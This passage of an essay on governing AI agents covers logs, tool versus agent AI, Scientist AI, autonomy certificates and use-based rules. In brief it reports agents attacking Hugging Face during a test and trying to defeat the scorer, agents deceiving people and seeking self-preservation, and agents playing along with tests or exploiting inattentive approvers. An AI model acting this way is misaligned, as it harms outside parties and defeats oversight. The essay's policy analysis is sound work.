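All these routes depend on evidence, which is why Kolt calls for new technical infrastructure as well as new law. Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed some of this infrastructure in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), including agent identifiers and activity logs. An identifier lets others know they are dealing with an agent, and can include details such as which system it is and who is responsible for it. An activity log records an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

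Together they would let a court establish that the agent read the fraudster's message at 9:14, changed the supplier's record at 9:15 and never received the bank's warning. The identifier would link the payment to one version of the agent. If forty other workshops had already reported the same fraud with that version, the builder could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it. But a log can't reliably show why the model acted as it did, because the reasons a model gives may not be the real ones.

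Logs could also help prove causation in a way that is impossible with a human clerk. An expert could give the agent the same inputs a thousand times, with and without the missing safeguard. If the agent pays the fraudster with probability *p* without it and *q* with it, and the safeguard never causes a bad payment, the chance that it would have prevented this one is:

1 − q/p

Suppose the agent pays the fraudster in 400 of 1,000 runs without the safeguard and in 5 of 1,000 with it. The chance that the safeguard would have prevented the payment is then about 99%, well above the "more likely than not" standard that American and English civil courts usually apply. But the test requires a complete log and access to the old model. Developers regularly retire models, and a lawsuit can take years.

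The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That rule wouldn't cover the payment agent, and six months is short when claimants under the Product Liability Directive have three years to sue.

Keeping more records for longer reduces privacy. A full log of the payment agent's work would include much of the company's mailbox, with customers' addresses and perhaps an employee's sick note. Identifiers carry a different risk. If a personal assistant used the same one everywhere, shops, clinics and newspapers could combine their records of its user. Chan, Ezell and colleagues acknowledge the danger to privacy and warn that such measures could also concentrate power in whoever controls the data.

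Designers can reduce these drawbacks. An agent could show each service a different pseudonym that could be linked to its principal only under a court order. The deployer could keep the log and give an outside party only a cryptographic fingerprint of it every hour. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the log's contents but no longer matches if someone later alters the log. It can't show whether the deployer recorded everything.

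## Keeping AI tool-like or capping its autonomy

Liability and logs mostly help after an agent has caused harm. A more direct remedy is to keep AI systems as tools, or to limit how much agents may do on their own. People debated this long before anyone could build a useful general-purpose agent.

### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). The research group expected advanced AI to pursue goals and wanted to make those goals "friendly" to people. Karnofsky's main example, in a passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings, and the program has no goal that deceiving anyone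 would serve.

According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the result to the user, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Because most software separates calculating from acting, he thought a programmer who could build the agent could build the tool instead by replacing the instruction to act with an instruction to report.

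He expected the same to hold for artificial general intelligence, and hoped that people could use such a tool to work out how to build a safe agent. If the tool needed more data, it could propose a way to collect it, and people could drop particular review steps once experience showed that the process worked. Claude Code users do something similar when they switch to automatic approval after hundreds of sessions, though their approval covers actions of every kind, not just data collection.

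### Why critics doubted that tools would be safe, or last

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied that "just make suggestions" is much easier to say than to program. A chess program may choose a move by searching through billions of positions, and no player can read through that search. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. The user then has to trust the answer, so the human check achieves little.

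Rewarding the tool for answers that people understand, or for forecasts that come true, can create new problems. A forecast that a company will fail might come true because it scares off the company's lenders. Yudkowsky concluded that designers of tools would need much the same expertise as designers of safe agents. He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software, pointing out that computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without human approval. He argued that tools weren't an obviously safe choice, not that they were the wrong one.

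The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that people won't settle for tools anyway. One reason is speed. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a task takes, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This speedup can never exceed 1/*h*. If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, better software can at most double the firm's speed. Suppose the furniture maker's assistant takes 60 seconds to prepare a payment and the clerk takes 20 to approve it. Software that works 100 times faster would cut the total from 80 seconds to 20.6. The clerk would then account for 97% of that time, so a company gains more by removing the clerk as its software improves.

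Chess shows that the person can also become the weaker part of a human-AI team. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's other reason is that agents should be better at thinking as well as acting. A system that chooses which data to examine, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a hard case can learn more than one that uses only what it is given. An agent can also match any tool by choosing not to act, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool.

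That last step assumes the agent has learned when not to act. The payment agent could do as well as the assistant on the timber invoice by leaving it for the clerk, but only if it recognised that it should. The argument is also about performance, whereas a buyer has to consider how much harm the agent's worst mistake could do.

Karnofsky moved some way towards his critics. He had guessed that the difference between tools and agents explained why so few AI experts worried about the technology's risks, but he gave up that guess after getting to know the field better (Karnofsky, 2016, *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*). His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds technical reasons for his change of view. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and deep learning makes it extremely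 hard to see how a system reached its answer. He still saw some potential in tools, but thought the approach more likely to be infeasible than he once had.

### Drexler's many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services with bounded tasks, and rejected the idea that it had to be a single general-purpose system. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It might contain extensive knowledge of chemistry and history but use it only to translate. Other services could design, test and monitor new ones, so the collection could do almost anything without containing an agent that pursued its own goals. Some services would be agents, but stable ones built for particular tasks.

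Drexler also answered the argument from speed. He expected direct AI control in missile defence and high-frequency trading because they reward whoever responds first. But a government or company may take months to choose a strategy. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and leaders lose little by choosing among them. By this reasoning, the furniture maker might let software check bank details in milliseconds while its owner still decides whether to change suppliers.

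The weak point is that nothing forces people to stop at services. Drexler accepts that, without imposed constraints, anyone with a comprehensive set of services could use them to build a general agent. He hopes that equally capable security services will already exist by then. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that he says little about the circumstances in which people would want agents anyway.

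### What agents have settled since 2025

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. Companies now sell agents that write code, browse the web and pay invoices, and many Claude Code users let an AI reviewer check actions instead of approving each one themselves.

But commercial pressure doesn't always favour more autonomy. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the levels where an agent only helps, advises or acts under supervision. ExxonMobil keeps its oilfield system advisory so that a failure is only a bad recommendation, which an engineer can reject. The company could move its data-repair system down to advice only, or back up to supervised action as the means of undoing mistakes improve. ExxonMobil would bear much of the cost of a ruined well itself, so it has more reason to be careful than a company whose agent mostly endangers other people.

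Drexler's later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, cites today's "agentic" workflows as support for his view, because he sees them as organised sets of bounded tasks. This is partly right, and ExxonMobil's systems are a good example. But a few general-purpose models do most of this work, often in agents that choose their own steps.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to fit into Drexler's account. He writes that bounded tasks don't give a system reasons to seek resources or protect itself. OpenAI's agents had a bounded task, a hacking test, and hundreds of them still attacked an outside company. Drexler could fairly answer that OpenAI had failed to contain them, and that a well-designed service would have had no way to reach outside systems. But a developer can't rely on the task alone to limit what an agent does.

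Karnofsky was right that a general system can run as a tool, since the same model can answer questions in a chat window or operate a computer. But a language model's stated reasons are unreliable, which weakens his hope that a tool would show its reasoning. Gwern points out that GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, was already good at imitating agents. A developer can therefore train a system only to predict and still get most of what an agent needs.

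The spread of agents shows what people will buy, but it does not answer the original safety question of whether a tool far more capable than its users would inform them honestly or steer them.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) revives the case for tools by proposing a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. The paper cites experiments in which agents deceived people or pursued goals nobody had given them, such as self-preservation, and argues that precaution calls for a safer alternative. One part of the Scientist AI would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would state how uncertain they were, and neither would be trained to imitate or please people. Not training for imitation addresses Gwern's point that GPT-3 learned to imitate agents from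 human-written text.

In case others keep building agents, Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail. It could estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. Claude Code's AI reviewer serves a similar purpose, but it is the kind of model Bengio and colleagues distrust.

Such a guardrail would have to assess more than single actions. If it allowed anything with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, an agent that took 100 actions just below the limit could still have almost a 1% chance of causing harm. In the furniture maker's case, it would have to predict that changing a supplier's bank details would probably lead to a payment to a fraudster. A good predictor could in principle do this, since it would estimate the consequences of the change. But it would need to model the situation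 about as well as the agent does, and nobody has yet shown that a non-agentic system can match the best agents at this. Gwern's argument implies that it can't, because a non-agentic system couldn't choose its own experiments.

### Bans on some agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors, ranks AI systems by how much control people hand over to them. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance. Mitchell and her co-authors argue that the risks to people grow with each transfer of control, and that full autonomy adds too little benefit to justify the final transfer. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported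 some 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems.

Their ranking measures control over the program, which is a poor guide to harm. The payment agent falls below the top level because it uses a fixed set of tools, yet it can send €4,800 to a fraudster. An agent that can write any code inside a sealed simulation may be harmless. Feng and colleagues think careful development of fully autonomous agents may be justified in such closed environments. They add that a person can sometimes make the result worse if the material is too complex for them to follow.

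*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), by Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, focuses more narrowly on agents that choose plans by how well they expect each plan to serve a goal over a long period. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind could have reason to secure its reward by stopping people from interfering.

Cohen and colleagues argue that testing can't rule this out. A capable agent might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, while a test realistic enough to fool it would give it a real opportunity to do harm. So they propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and control the resources needed to make them. The Hugging Face agents' efforts to defeat the scorer give the worry some support.

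The words "sufficiently" and "long-term" are hard to apply. Developers often train today's agents first to predict text and then, with rewards, to complete tasks, and it is debatable whether that makes them long-term planners. A deployer can also keep a short-term planner working for months by giving it a schedule and a file of notes. A regulator would need a measurable threshold, but time horizons still depend too much on the choice of tasks to provide a precise one.

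### How autonomy certificates would work

Feng and colleagues propose a cap that varies with the agent. A certificate would state the highest of their five levels at which a particular agent may operate. The process would run as follows:

1. The developer chooses a level and prepares an "autonomy case", which sets out evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher.
2. It submits the case to an outside body, along with a working copy of the agent for private testing. The body could be a government institute, a non-profit such as METR or a company.
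3. The body runs its own tests. If the results match the case, it issues the certificate. Otherwise it asks for a new version of the agent or of the case.
4. The certificate names the maximum level for a given model, prompts, tools and environment. It stays with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.
5. If the developer changes any of these, the certificate may no longer hold, and the developer has to apply again. Minor updates could get a faster review.

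Suppose the payment agent has a certificate for level 4, so it needs approval for consequential payments. If its builder added a tool for editing the supplier database, the builder would have to show that the agent still asked for approval when it should. A supplier's agent could read the certificate before agreeing to deal with the payment agent. Certificates could also help developers combine agents. In a group of only level 1 agents, every agent would wait for instructions and none would give them, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

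Proving with test runs that an agent will go "no higher" is difficult. After 300 tests with no unapproved payments, the outside body could be 95% confident only that the agent skips approval less than 1% of the time. The case would be much stronger if ordinary software held each payment until somebody approved it, because the body could then inspect that software.

Prompts also make certification difficult. If a certificate covers only exact instructions, each workshop that edits them might need its own certificate, but a certificate that allows any instructions can't guarantee much about behaviour. A workable version would probably certify the limits that the builder has locked and leave customers free to change the rest.

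### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and task completion for the company's own models, but doesn't set a maximum level of autonomy. A model has to accept being shut down, and it should fail a task if it can finish it only by getting around a rule.

Microsoft's rule against workarounds covers behavior that a certificate could miss. For example, the agent that tried to publish an internal report on a public site could have done so at almost any autonomy level. Under the rule, it should have reported that its upload had failed. But an agent could run all year without supervision and still comply, provided it stopped when told to.

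Feng and colleagues want an outside body to check an agent, whereas Microsoft would apply its own code to its own models. The code also depends on training a model to follow it, and training a model not to do something is less dependable than withholding the permission to do it. Microsoft hadn't used the draft in training when the draft was published, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

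### How a cap can fail

A tool becomes an agent when someone puts it in a loop that acts on its answers. In Karnofsky's description, the two differ by one instruction, which a customer can change as easily as a developer can. A short script could ask the furniture maker's assistant what to do with each invoice, send the answer to the bank and repeat. This would turn the assistant into an agent, even though its developer would still be selling a tool. Scientist AI has the same weakness, because someone could ask it which action would probably earn the most money, carry out the answer and ask again.

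People can complete the feedback loop by acting on a tool's output, without any script. Gwern notes that drivers who follow a navigation app change the traffic it predicts, and can make an area's congestion worse. A cap on products sold as agents would miss all of these cases. Limits work better where actions take effect, such as at the bank account, and Singapore's framework also favors putting them there.

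Some developers' safety policies treat a model as more dangerous once it can complete certain tasks alone, such as earning its own income. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that can earn its own income and a level 4 agent that fails only because it needs someone to click "approve". In practice, the two agents are about equally dangerous.

How much an approval requirement reduces risk depends on how carefully the approver checks each action. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If approvers did no better, a level 4 agent would keep about 86% of the risk of the same agent at level 5, and an official who compared only the certificates would overestimate the difference. Feng and colleagues also warn that a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive approver, gradually getting permission for riskier actions.

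Competition rewards companies that supervise less. For a company that bears its own losses, approving a payment is worthwhile only if

c < d × q × L

where *c* is the cost of one approval, *d* the share of bad payments that the approver catches, *q* the chance that a payment is bad and *L* the loss. At a wage of €30 an hour, a careful 38.6-second review costs about €0.32. If the clerk catches 13.6% of bad payments, one payment in 1,000 is bad and each bad one costs €4,800, the review saves €0.65 on average. If a better agent makes only one bad payment in 10,000, the review saves less than €0.07, and the company has good reason to drop it.

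That may be the right decision when the company would bear the whole loss. It is more troubling when the losses fall on others, because the company doesn't count them. Voluntary certificates and company codes can't correct this, since a firm that ignores them saves the cost of supervision. A legal cap could, at least among firms within reach of the law. Karnofsky argued in 2012 that anyone who released an agent to gain power would already be ignoring ordinary caution, so security measures, rather than persuasion, would have to stop them. Such measures are hard to apply to a model that anybody can download.

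### Regulating uses and harms instead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades as organisations learned to use them. They expect people to keep control of AI through familiar methods, including audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs. On this view, much of the debate overlooks the many options between approving every action an AI takes and giving up control.

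Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safety can be built into a model, because harm depends on context. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising a product or trying to steal a password. The email provider and the recipient's bank are better placed to tell. They therefore want rules that address particular uses and harms, and government investment in resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, limit and recover from damage. They oppose policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few developers, because such policies concentrate power and make everyone depend on the same few systems.

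This approach would work well in the timber invoice case. If the bank held payments when the account name didn't match, it would stop the fraud whether an agent, a script or a clerk sent the money. Nobody would have to decide whether the software counted as an agent or what autonomy level it had reached.

Rules about how AI is used help less when an agent does harm before anyone has put it to use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so such a rule had no customer or approved purpose to cover. Greater resilience, such as better defences at Hugging Face, might still have kept the agents out. But resilience improves largely through experience, as banks and software firms learn from each fraud how to stop the next. Cohen and colleagues want a ban because they think the first failure of a sufficiently capable agent might be too large to learn from, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect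 AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.
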